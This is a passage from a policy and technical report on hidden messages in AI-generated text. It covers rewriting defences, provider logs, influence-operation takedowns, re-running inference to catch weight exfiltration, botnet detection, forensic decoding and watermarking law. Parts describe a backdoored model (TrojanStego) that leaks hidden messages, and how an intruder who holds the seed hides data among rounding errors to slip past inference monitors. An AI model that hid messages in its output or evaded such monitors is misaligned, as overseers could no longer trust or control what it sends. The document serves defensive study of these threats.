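The most serious drawback of rewriting is that it can change what somebody said. In the 2023 study of hidden reasoning, paraphrasing had little effect on answers to maths questions but lowered the scores for open-ended answers by 8%. A fall in average quality may be acceptable in a chatbot, but changing "may" to "should" in a contract or a doctor's letter could outweigh any improvement in style.

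Automatic similarity scores are a poor safeguard against changes in meaning, because a text can score highly even if the rewriter has dropped a "not" or changed a dose. In Dimgba and Williams's test with repeated attempts, the average similarity between clean responses before and after the defence was 0.987, where 1 means identical. But the defence left 32 of the 48 responses unchanged, which raised the average. Among the 16 it rewrote, the average was 0.96 and the lowest was 0.92. The model that rewrote these responses also supplied the scores, and no person checked whether the meaning had stayed the same.

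Quotations and computer code have to stay as they are, because rewording a quotation makes it inaccurate and changing one character can break a program. A defender can exempt both from rewriting, but then Alice can hide her message in them. Checking quotations against the published source would prevent some of this. For code, a company could delete the comments and apply a standard format, although variable names could still carry a message.

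Rewriting can also remove or replace an AI provider's watermark, which could mislead anyone who later tests where an honest user's text came from. Dimgba and Williams note that a watermark can remain detectable after paraphrasing in long texts, so a simple yes-or-no signal made with a private watermark could also survive a rewrite if Alice wrote enough.

The computing required depends mainly on the size of the rewriting model. A model performs roughly two calculations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Rewriting 500 million 70-token posts a day with a 2-billion-parameter model would take about 3 × 10²⁰ calculations, which a few dozen modern graphics processors could probably manage. A model 100 times larger would make fewer mistakes but need 100 times as much computing. Rewriting would also delay every message.

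### Where rewriting everything is acceptable

Rewriting every message makes the most sense at a company's outbound gateway, where its messages leave the company. Wartime censors also worked at a border. A company can decide how its own messages are worded, tell its staff about the rewriting, and keep the originals in case a customer complains.

Replies and summaries written by an AI model are the best candidates for rewriting, because no employee chose their exact words. Rewriting them would also protect against a tampered model like the one in *TrojanStego*, whose hidden messages didn't survive paraphrasing. The rewriter should come from a different source than the model that wrote the text, because anyone who controls the rewriter's word choices could use them to hide messages.

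A company would still need to exempt contracts, code, quotations and medical or safety instructions from rewriting, and have a person review them where the risk of a leak justifies it. If the most sensitive secret is a single name or number, the company should instead restrict what the model or employee can see, because a faithful paraphrase would keep that name or number.

Rewriting every post on a public platform would be out of proportion to the threat, even where the law allowed it. If rewriting distorted only one post in 1,000, a platform with 500 million posts a day would attribute 500,000 distorted statements to its users daily. If one post in 100,000 hides a message, as assumed earlier, rewriting would disrupt at most 5,000 hidden messages a day, and a determined sender could switch to photographs. Exact wording also matters in jokes, poems, testimony and political statements, and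 people would no longer know whether a post contained its author's own words.

Removing invisible characters is much easier to justify on such a platform, as long as the filter keeps them where languages and emoji need them. A messaging service cannot clean or rewrite end-to-end encrypted messages on its servers.

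## Tracing senders through accounts, logs and devices

A perfectly secure scheme hides a message from anyone who studies the text, but not the fact that somebody posted the text from a particular account and device at a particular time, or that somebody else opened it. Investigators can follow those traces without knowing whether the text contains a hidden message.

### What each observer sees

Several organisations hold these traces, but each has only some of them.

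| Observer | What they can see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Prompts, replies, account and payment details, login times and internet addresses | Where the user posts the text, who reads it, and anything written with another model |
| Social platform | Posts, followers, logins, device details and often who viewed what | The prompts, and why a reader cares about a particular post |
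| Employer | Software, files and web traffic on company devices, and outgoing email | Personal phones and home computers |
| Network operator | When a customer connects to which service, and roughly how much data moves | The content of encrypted connections, and the real destination if the customer uses a VPN, which relays traffic through another server |
| Investigator holding a device | Models, keys, prompts, drafts and browsing history that are still on it | Anything the owner wiped or kept elsewhere, and the other person's device |

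Records from two observers can reveal much more when combined. An AI provider may know that a customer received a certain weather report at 9.02, and a platform may know that an anonymous account posted it at 9.05. Neither record is suspicious by itself, but together they probably identify the person behind the account.

### What an AI provider can find in its logs

If a provider keeps its customers' prompts and replies, it can search them for the text of a suspicious post. Two people almost never write the same 60 words independently, so an exact match of that length usually identifies the account that received the text. If the post was lightly edited, the provider can search for shared runs of, say, eight words, though a thorough paraphrase would defeat this search. The provider also has to check that its reply came before the post, because a customer may have pasted in something already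 public. A watermark can indicate which company to ask, even though it doesn't identify the user.

All this depends on how long the provider keeps its logs, which privacy rules may limit.

The prompts may also show how Alice used the model. If she asked a chatbot to spell out a word with the first letters of its sentences, the instruction is in the log. If she asks for eight versions of every post and publishes one, she could be sending three hidden bits with each post, though she might only be picking the version she likes best.

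A provider can make its models less convenient for hidden messages by withholding token probabilities, which Bob needs to decode most of the better schemes. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, checked three companies' documentation in August 2026. Anthropic's main interface had no field for token probabilities, OpenAI's feature list for GPT-5.6 didn't include them, and Google was phasing them out for Gemini 3. Withholding them also hinders anyone trying to use Mächtle and colleagues' seed channel on a company's own model. Slower codes that Bob can read from the words alone would still work.

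### What propagandists revealed in their prompts

Even operators who publish carefully can be careless about what they type into a chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes how the company banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran, that were used for covert propaganda campaigns.

The Russian group ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the organisation's published material was original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Even a perfect detector of AI text would not have flagged that research.

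Russian operators of influence campaigns exposed themselves by using ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors. The reports revealed details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators used VPNs because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but a VPN doesn't hide prompts from OpenAI, and they wrote most of theirs in Russian.

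Prompts like these are more reliable evidence of what the operators did than of what they achieved. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the Russians took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI therefore looked for matching press reports before it accepted a claim.

The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. Its members mostly prompted ChatGPT in Persian and also used it to draft internal reports. One of the invented journalists, "Ervin B. Hoskins", was presented as an American freelance writer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes screenshots of his account information, in which X showed a connection through a "West Asia android app" and Instagram placed his account in Iran.

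Operators who try to hide their origin can leave evidence of it in their prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes operators who told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic signs that they were Russian. The posts may have read better as a result, but the instruction stayed in the prompts. OpenAI began by investigating social media posts and eventually exposed a fake institute with its own website. Of the 36 articles it sampled from the site, 34 were copies of other people's work.

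As far as anyone has reported, none of these groups hid messages in its text. If one had, its prompts and account details would have been just as revealing. But each provider sees only how people use its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian group that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. One company's logs may therefore contain only a small part of a campaign.

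### Re-running a logged request

Prompts are much less useful against an intruder who has taken over the provider's software, because the intruder can hide data in replies to ordinary questions. The provider can instead check whether each reply follows from the random numbers that its software was supposed to use. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed such a check to stop intruders from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

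The company logs every prompt and reply, with the model version and the seed. A separate computer, which the intruder can't reach, picks some records at random and runs the model over the prompt and the finished reply. The intruder must not be able to predict which records it will pick, or he could hide his data in the others. A single pass gives the model's scores at every position, so checking a reply takes less time than writing it did.

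In many systems, the seed produces a random number gᵢ for each token i, and the software picks the token with the largest value of

lᵢ / T + gᵢ,

where lᵢ is the model's score for the token and T is the temperature. The checking computer has the seed, so it can work out which token should have won at each position and compare it with the one in the reply.

Rounding differences can keep honest replies from matching. If "grey" has a total of 7.31 and "overcast" has 7.30, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order. If the totals are 9.2 and 7.3, rounding is unlikely to explain why a reply used "overcast". The check therefore has to consider how close the totals were as well as whether the token changed.

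In tests on Qwen3-30B, Rinberg and colleagues limited an undetected intruder to less than 0.5% of the information he could otherwise have sent. They estimate that, under this limit, stealing a one-terabyte model through normal traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They report the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, which is a large difference for a company checking thousands of replies a day.

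A patient intruder can keep every single reply within normal variation. A company can catch him by combining evidence from many replies, but if it simply waits for something odd to happen, an honest server will eventually raise an alarm too. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues solved this with a running score that starts at 1. After each reply, the software multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q).

Here A is 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is an upper estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and λ determines how strongly the score reacts. The software sets λ using only earlier replies.

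Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A suspicious reply multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other reply halves it. If the server is honest and one reply in ten is suspicious, the average factor is

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. By a standard theorem, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is then at most one in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. If an intruder makes six replies in ten suspicious, the score typically passes 200 after about seven replies.

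The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch. Its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, allowing for errors in estimating q. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested it on four models, using 1,000 sequences of 250 replies for each setting. Some intruders knew the seed, so they could limit their changes to places where the top two tokens were nearly tied, which is where rounding errors also change tokens.

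| Model | Honest tokens that differ when re-run | Median replies before an alarm, intruder without the seed | Sequences caught, intruder with the seed, medium rate | Sequences caught, intruder with the seed, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 46% at 0.018 bits per token | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |
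| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |

The method caught every intruder who lacked the seed and never raised a false alarm. An intruder with the seed could hide data among the normal errors of the two most error-prone models. At 0.030 bits per token, 250 replies from Qwen3-30B-A3B would carry about 2,100 bits, enough for eight encryption keys. A provider should therefore keep the seed on a separate system, although an intruder who takes over a whole server may find it anyway.

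Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested an older rule, based on Rinberg's work, that raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It missed every intruder without the seed and flagged nearly all the honest sequences. The comparison is a little unfair, since Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine alarms over time.

The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the 1,000 sequences for each setting were different combinations of the same 250 replies. The 1% guarantee holds only if the server was clean when the company measured its normal errors and if customers' questions stay similar. After a software update, the company has to measure them again.

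Re-running the model also can't detect tampering like that in *TrojanStego*, because leaking is part of the tampered model's normal behavior. It can't detect a customer who hides a message by choosing among several unaltered replies, either.

Neither these checks nor the provider's logs cover an open-weight model that Alice runs on her own computer. A determined sender would probably use such a model, so defenders also need evidence from the places where she posts and the devices she uses.

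### How platforms find accounts that act together

A platform can look for accounts that behave alike, whatever their posts contain. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) lists the usual signals as the timing of activity, reposts of the same material and links to the same websites. Software calculates how similar each pair of accounts is, then groups those that closely resemble each other. A platform can add information that outsiders don't have, such as shared devices, phone numbers or internet addresses.

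Suppose 100,000 links circulate in a month, and two accounts each share 100 of them at random. On average they have

100 × 100 / 100,000 = 0.1

links in common, so chance is a poor explanation for 20. Real people don't choose at random, of course. Two fans of the same football club will share many of the same match reports, so an obscure link in common means more than a popular one.

A coincidence that is rare for any one pair of accounts can be common across a large platform. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a coincidence with a probability of one in a million would affect about 500,000 of them. Looking for groups in which many accounts match in several ways is safer than relying on a single match between two accounts. Even then, a moderator has to distinguish a fake network from campaigners who have openly agreed to post at the same time.

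Yang and Menczer studied a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that they named fox8. The accounts promoted cryptocurrency, and their operators apparently used ChatGPT to write posts. Yang and Menczer started by searching for the phrase "as an ai language model", which ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. Some operators had failed to filter out these refusals, so their accounts posted them.

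The refusals alone didn't identify the network. Yang and Menczer checked 100 of the 9,112 accounts that had posted the phrase and judged 76 to be human users, presumably just discussing ChatGPT. But some of the others kept linking to the same three supposed news websites. The websites' owners had registered the domains within two days of each other in February 2023, and all three sites ran from the same IP address.

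The fox8 accounts also followed each other in a suspiciously uniform pattern. Each followed about 13 others in the network and had about 13 followers there, with little variation. On a normal social network, most people have few followers and some have a great many. Pairs of fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to reply to each other as pairs in a comparison group of people who had posted the same phrase.

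Yang and Menczer chose the 1,140 accounts for linking to the three websites, so the shared links aren't independent evidence that the accounts belonged together. The registration dates and follower patterns are better evidence. Their method would have missed any fox8 account that never linked to those sites. Text detectors and a well-known bot detector were little help, and even experts found it hard to identify individual accounts.

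An operator today could avoid the refusals with a simple filter or an open-weight model that refuses less often. Creating 1,140 believable accounts with separate devices, varied friends and irregular habits is much more work, and hiding the accounts' instructions in stego text wouldn't reduce that work.

### Messages that thousands of strangers can read

Investigators often identify a group's members by mapping who calls, writes to or pays whom. This is much harder if Alice leaves her messages in public posts, because Bob can read them without ever contacting her. If 10,000 people view a post, at least 9,999 of them have nothing to do with her.

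If an investigator knows that ten posts carried messages, he can ask the platform which users saw all ten. This will rule out most casual viewers but not Alice's regular readers, so Bob can stay hidden by being one of them. If she has 500 regular readers, the list will never get much shorter than 500.

The list may still be useful when there is other evidence. Suppose secrets are leaking from a laboratory that employs one in every 5,000 people. A group of 500 ordinary readers would include 0.1 employees on average, so finding one would be a good reason to look more closely. It wouldn't be proof, especially if Alice posts about a subject that interests scientists.

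Even this depends on knowing which posts matter and on the platform recording who saw them. Bob may read without logging in or use a copy on another site. In Bauer and colleagues' system, the receiver checked every post under a hashtag for messages meant for him, so his viewing history wouldn't reveal which sender he was interested in.

The sender is usually easier to investigate than the receiver. Alice has to log in to post, and the platform may record her device, location and working hours. If she downloads a language model, her network operator or employer may notice a download of several gigabytes from a site that distributes models, though many hobbyists download models too.

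Bob may also reveal himself by acting on a message. If someone arrives at a remote car park an hour after each of five posts, the timing suggests a link, even if nobody can read the hidden messages. This surveillance takes many people, so an agency needs a suspect before it starts.

### What a seized key can prove

The strongest evidence is usually on somebody's device, as it was in the Russian agents' case. For AI-generated text, an investigator would look for the key, the exact model file, the prompts and the settings, and should copy them all before anyone updates the software.

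An informant may be able to supply the same things. One who hands over a key can also help decode old posts and explain what short instructions meant. But he may be lying to protect himself or win a reward, so the investigator should test the key on posts the informant could not have written.

A decoder produces some bits even from an innocent text, so the investigator has to show that the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. A long, readable sentence or a matching check value may be enough.

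How convincing a match is depends on how many combinations the investigator tried. If he makes N attempts and the check value has k bits, he should expect about

N / 2ᵏ

matches by chance. Suppose he tries 50 possible passwords, ten versions of a model and 20 combinations of prompt and settings on each of 1,000 posts. That is ten million attempts. With a 16-bit check, about 150 of them would succeed by accident. With a 64-bit check, the chance of even one accidental match is less than one in a trillion.

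Short messages without a built-in check are the most dangerous to interpret. Suppose an investigator reads the first letters of five sentences, looking for a word. There are about 11.9 million possible results, of which perhaps 5,000 are English words. If all letters were equally common, trying ten such rules on 1,000 texts would produce about four words by chance. If one of them were "bombs", a jury that saw only that text would be badly misled.

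The seed channel has the same problem on a larger scale, because a search through 4.3 billion seeds always produces a best match. If the investigator knows the prompt, he can estimate how many wrong seeds would fit by multiplying 2³² by the probabilities of all the tokens. He should expect about one wrong seed to fit if those probabilities multiply to 2⁻³², and 1/256 if they multiply to 2⁻⁴⁰. Without the prompt, Mächtle and colleagues recovered almost no correct seeds from 100 tokens, and for two of their six models they never recovered one from computer code. The investigator would also need a seized key that turns the seeds of several posts into a readable message.

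Investigators should write down their method before decoding anything and report every attempt, including failures. They should also run the same key on innocent posts from similar accounts. If it produces messages there too, the result is worthless. A second examiner should repeat the work.

The key also has to exist independently of the text. For any text and any message with the same number of bits, someone can calculate a string that turns one into the other. An examiner who works out a long key after seeing a post can therefore decode the post into any message of that length. A short password found on paper in the suspect's flat is far better evidence.

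A decoded message doesn't prove who wrote it. Anyone with the shared secret key can create new messages, including an informant or a police officer after a seizure. The platform's timestamps can show that a post existed before the seizure, and its login records may connect the post to a device. Finding the key on a phone doesn't prove that the owner read the message, so the prosecution would also want evidence that the owner opened the post or acted on it.

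### Choosing which checks to combine

A company guarding data should start by limiting what its employees and AI systems can see. It should then add the cheap controls: keeping logs for approved AI tools, watching for unapproved model files on company devices, checking downloaded models against the developer's published files, and cleaning or rewriting AI replies at the outbound gateway. A company that runs its own models can also add random re-runs, keeping the seed and the checking computer where the main server can't reach them. Any company should examine an employee's device only when several of these records point to the same person.

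Limits on volume protect large files much better than small secrets. Suppose a company's assistant writes ten million tokens a day and an intruder can hide 0.03 bits in each token without raising an alarm. The intruder would need more than seven years to steal a 100-megabyte database, but just over a minute to steal an encryption key. The company should keep such keys away from the assistant and replace them regularly.

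A platform can't restrict what its users know, and it doesn't know who most of them are. It should remove invisible characters except where a language or emoji needs them, and look for groups of accounts with matching behaviour and infrastructure. Text detectors are worth running only on accounts that look suspicious for other reasons. When the platform finds a network, it should save the login, device and viewing records before closing the accounts, and tell AI providers which posts to look for in their logs. It can act against the network because its accounts are fake, without proving that any post hides a message.

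A state agency does best to start with a person who has access to secrets, unexplained money or a known link to a foreign service. It can then request records about that person from the platform, the network operator and any AI provider involved, using whatever legal authority it needs. If the records support the suspicion, searching the suspect's devices is more likely to produce a readable message than any analysis of public posts. Investigators who find a key have to decide whether to make arrests or keep reading the messages. The FBI watched the Russian agents for nearly five more years, which helped it learn about their contacts but left them free to work.

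## Choosing among rules and policies

Laws that require companies to mark AI-generated text do almost nothing about private hidden messages. A spy who runs an open-weight model at home can leave the mark out, and a text that carries the required watermark can still hide a message in its sentence lengths. Broader measures, such as scanning private messages or banning software, would affect far more people and still miss careful senders. The measures worth adopting are narrower. Companies can disclose what their watermarks carry, platforms can remove invisible characters, and courts can approve searches of particular suspects' devices.

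### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark the text, images, audio and video their systems produce so that software can detect that AI made or altered them. The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' tools, as far as technically feasible. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm Cooley, systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*.

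Article 50(4) covers deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems. If they publish AI text to inform the public on a matter of public interest, they must say that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines on Article 50 who falls outside these duties. People who use a chatbot for purely personal reasons do not have to disclose anything, although the company behind the chatbot must still mark its output. A platform that only carries other people's AI text is not a deployer. Open-source AI systems must comply, but someone who publishes a model without a finished system around it does not have to.

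### What the code of practice says about text

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign and follow to show that they comply. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July and 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, three Chinese developers of open-weight models, were not on the list, but they still have to obey the law if they supply AI systems in the EU. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects companies that don't sign to face closer scrutiny, but notes that much depends on how national authorities enforce the rules.

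The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires two marks for text inside a file such as a PDF: signed metadata (information attached to the file) and a watermark in the text itself. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Plain text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark, because current watermarks are too unreliable at that length. A 280-character post has about 70 tokens, so most social media posts fall below the limit.

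Some longer texts may also go undetected. Anthropic watermarks Claude's output worldwide, but warns that text from six older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature or the cut-offs for unlikely tokens.

The code sets no limit on how many bits a watermark may carry. It encourages companies to record the name of the AI system, the provider and the time, and to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata. If a watermark contains additional information, the detector has to include it in the results, so a secret user number would breach the code. A user number that the company disclosed might not, but it would be personal data, and the company would have to handle it in line with EU privacy law.

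Signatories must offer a free detector. For watermarks in plain text, they may restrict it to verified experts such as police, journalists and researchers, but only until more reliable methods are available, because an unreliable result could mislead the public. Anyone who runs a test can download a signed result with the time and a hash, a short code computed from the exact text. This would help an investigator prove later which text the detector examined. The provider must delete the submitted text right after the test, so it can't collect the texts that police find suspicious.

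By 2 February 2027, signatories also have to make their watermark detectors work together. One way is to use a signpost, a mark that anyone can read, showing which company's detector to use. If a company put signposts in plain text, Bob could see whether Alice had used its chatbot without having to apply for access to the detector himself. That would make the one-bit signal described earlier easier to read, but sentence lengths would still carry more information.

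The code also allows companies to log their models' replies, but doesn't require it. Companies that do must give users some control over what is stored and for how long. The code expressly creates no general duty to log or monitor prompts, so investigators can't count on it to preserve them. Prompts gave OpenAI some of its best evidence against the Russian and Iranian propaganda groups.

### Marking laws in China and California

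| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, Article 50 | Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content | AI Transparency Act |
| Start date | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, after a 2025 amendment |
| Covers text | Yes | Yes | No, only images, video and audio |
| Hidden information | Under the code, a watermark in plain text of 200 tokens or more | Metadata with the provider's name or code and a content number | Provider, system, time and a unique identifier |
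| Platforms | Should preserve marks, but have no duty under Article 50 | Must check metadata and label AI content | Large platforms must show origin data from 2027 |

China's rules are the broadest. They require both visible and hidden labels, and users must declare any AI content they post. A user can ask for text without a visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. The rules also forbid people to remove or forge labels maliciously, or to supply tools for doing so. The content number in a file's metadata could lead investigators to an account if the provider kept matching records, but it is lost when somebody copies the text into a post.

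California's law requires providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free public detector that does not reveal personal information about whoever made the content. This is a useful model for other laws, but California's law does not cover text, so it has no direct effect on the messages discussed here.

### Why marking laws miss private messages

Article 50 helps readers find out whether AI produced a text, but it doesn't restrict what else the text contains. Suppose Alice runs an open-weight model on her laptop and posts a weather report with a hidden message. Nobody has broken a marking rule. The developer published only a model, so it had no duty to add a watermark. Alice isn't informing the public on a matter of public interest, so she doesn't have to disclose her use of AI. The platform isn't a deployer, so the disclosure duty doesn't apply to it.

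The answer might be different if Alice worked for a front company with its own AI system. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that develops a system in-house can be both provider and deployer, so the front company might have to add a watermark. It could comply and still hide messages elsewhere in the text. A fine for a missing watermark is also unlikely to deter someone already committing espionage. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

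The law comes closer to covering publishers of propaganda. The guidelines treat a foreign publisher as a deployer if it posts AI-written articles about current events on a globally accessible website. The Russian-run research organisation in Latin America might therefore have had to label any such articles. But it could have avoided labelling them by having an editor review and take responsibility for each one, and much of its material was original human research anyway.

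### Nine options and where they come from

Some proposals concern AI-generated content directly. The human rights group WITNESS, in its *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026), wanted companies to disclose which tools and models had produced a piece of content, while protecting by default any data traceable to a person. The code itself contains rules on who may use detectors. Other proposals, such as scanning private messages, compelling suspects to hand over keys and banning software, come from the much older argument over encryption, and their supporters mostly had readable messages or ordinary encrypted files in mind.

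| Option | What it would catch | Who escapes | Who pays | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing and limiting watermark payloads | Hidden user numbers | Anyone with a private model | Providers and auditors | WITNESS and the EU code, in part |
| Restricting detectors | People who edit and retest until a mark disappears | People who rewrite without testing | Members of the public, who can't check a text | EU code |
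| Customer checks and withheld probabilities | Careless users of commercial models | Users of open-weight models | Customers and researchers | Banking rules and AI companies' practice |
| Cleaning by platforms | Invisible characters | Anyone who hides messages in wording | Platforms, and users whose text the filter damages | Research on filters |
| Funding steganalysis | Flawed schemes and some tampered models | Users of perfectly secure schemes | Taxpayers and companies | Gaps in current research |
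| Scanning private messages | Known files and readable text | Users of stego text | Everyone who uses the service | Encryption debate |
| Compelling keys | Suspects already found with the software | People who refuse or give a false key | Innocent people with no key to give | Encryption debate |
| Banning tools | Users of well-known apps | State agencies and competent programmers | Activists and researchers | Encryption debate |
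| Limiting open-weight models | Some users of future models | Anyone who has a copy already | Developers, researchers and small companies | Wider AI policy debate |

### Rules for watermarks and detectors

A limit on payload size alone wouldn't protect users from being identified. A service with a billion users needs about 30 bits to give each one a unique number, because 2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion. An eight-bit limit would allow only 256 values per text, but a company could put a different quarter of a 32-bit number into each of four texts. Anyone who knew that the same person had posted all four could put the number back together.

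Limiting what the payload may refer to makes more sense. A rule could allow the provider, model version and date, and forbid anything that identifies a user, an account or a prompt. This would fit the distinction WITNESS draws and remove the small channel that Alice would have if a watermark contained her account number or part of her prompt. Companies would lose a convenient way to trace abuse, but they could still search their logs for the text of a suspicious post.

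Outsiders can't check such a rule by studying the text, because Zamir showed that a payload can be undetectable without the key. Bontcheva and colleagues give regulators a better way to check, by requiring signatories to provide documentation and access to their marking and detection systems on a reasoned request. A regulator could use this to inspect the code that builds the payload and compare it with the software the company runs. The burden would be modest, since only providers with a watermark would need an inspection.

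Restricting access to detectors makes marks harder to remove by trial and error, but it also leaves most people unable to check an accusation that they used AI, or to notice that somebody has forged a mark. A provider should check carefully who is behind an application for expert access, because researchers and civil society groups are among those who can apply, and the Russian groups that OpenAI exposed ran a fake research organisation and a fake institute. Once a provider has accepted an expert group, the code requires it to give that group free access with no limit on the number of requests. The provider may keep minimal traffic records to prevent abuse, and these could at least reveal an unusually heavy user.

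### Checks by AI companies and platforms

Identity checks on customers would help most against people who use a commercial model carelessly. If providers verified identity documents, investigators who matched a post to an account would also have a name. But a state agency can supply false documents or pay a stranger to open the account, and a sender who runs a model at home would not go through the check. Every ordinary customer would also have to give a chatbot company proof of identity, which is a serious burden for a journalist or abuse victim who needs anonymity. A database of those documents would attract thieves.

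A more proportionate rule would apply checks only to features that make hiding messages easier. Most of the better schemes require the model's token probabilities, which several companies already withhold. Researchers have legitimate uses for them, such as studying how certain a model is of its answers. A provider could give the probabilities to verified research customers without checking anyone else. The rule wouldn't stop anyone with an open-weight model, so it is worth adopting only if the checks take little effort.

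Lawmakers could require platforms to remove invisible characters except where a language or emoji needs them. Such a filter would cost platforms little, and it would also hinder people who use these characters to disguise malicious code or fool spam filters. Lawmakers would have to coordinate this requirement with the EU code, because the filter would delete any invisible characters that a company used as signposts. The code's signatories have until February 2027 to choose a method, so it would be sensible to resolve this conflict before they choose.

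Requiring platforms to reword every post would go much too far. It would distort what users said and often remove the watermarks that Article 50 requires companies to add. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve those watermarks.

Funding research on steganalysis costs little compared with most other options and restricts nobody. It can't produce a detector for perfectly secure text, so the money would be better spent on measuring base rates, testing popular software for mistakes, checking downloaded models for tampering and training police examiners to avoid accidental matches. The code already encourages companies to set up shared tests and simulated attacks for watermarks, and these could include trying to smuggle a payload through a provider's marking system.

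### Scanning private messages

Since 2022, the EU has been negotiating a law on scanning messages for child abuse material, which critics call Chat Control. The Commission's original proposal included end-to-end encrypted messages, but negotiators have provisionally excluded them, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). While they work on permanent rules, a temporary regulation lets companies scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028. The owners of services such as Outlook, Gmail and Instagram can use software to search for images and videos of abuse, according to Kurier's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* (2026).

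The main disagreement is over whose messages companies may search, and for what. At least nine governments want to allow voluntary searches for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online intending to abuse them, according to a German diplomatic cable from 18 November described in *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026). The European Parliament wants to limit searches to known material and particular users, with approval in advance. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) described much the same conflict in June, when governments wanted to let companies scan everyone and Parliament wanted to require them to scan suspects.

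The digital rights campaigner Breyer (2026) reported in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* that a round of talks in September ended without a deal on permanent scanning. Governments' representatives were due to discuss a new negotiating mandate on 2 December, and the next talks with Parliament were scheduled for 8 December. Without an agreement, the temporary rules continue to apply until they expire.

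None of these versions would find a message hidden in word choices. A search for known images compares each file with a list of files that investigators have already identified, so it would miss a stego text, which is always new. Grooming detectors judge a conversation by its apparent subject, which in Alice's case is the weather. A scanner on the phone itself would have the same difficulty, because the sentences already look harmless before they are encrypted.

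Text is also a poor way to send the material that this law targets. A 100-kilobyte picture contains 800,000 bits, so hiding it would take 500,000 to 1.2 million tokens with the chat models discussed earlier. A 20-character web address would need only 100 to 240 tokens. An offender could send a hidden link but would still have to store the pictures somewhere, where investigators can look for them.

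Lawmakers could extend scanning to include a statistical test for hidden messages, but the false alarms described earlier would then occur in private conversations. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists already oppose indiscriminate scanning for abuse material. The case for scanning is much stronger for known images than for hidden text, because a reviewer can confirm an image by looking at it but can't confirm a hidden message without the key.

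Scanning encrypted messages might make steganography more popular. Few people need to disguise their conversations as ordinary text while they can use a private messenger. If they lost that option, more of them would have a reason to do so, including many with nothing criminal to hide.

### Making suspects hand over keys

British police have been able to demand decryption keys since October 2007, under Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. An investigator who has lawfully obtained protected data can require a person to make it readable or, in some cases, to surrender the key. The investigator needs permission, usually from a judge, and reasonable grounds to believe the person has the key. The demand must be necessary and proportionate. Refusing can lead to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency.

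This power works best on something obviously encrypted, such as a locked hard drive. With good stego text, the investigator first has to show that there is anything to decrypt, and a weather post is no evidence of that. If police find hiding software and a list of prompts on Alice's laptop, they have much better grounds, but they may then be able to read the message without her help.

Alice could also pretend to comply, for instance by handing over a false prompt for a Calgacus text. A spy could refuse, since five years in prison may look better than an espionage conviction, which can carry a life sentence in Britain.

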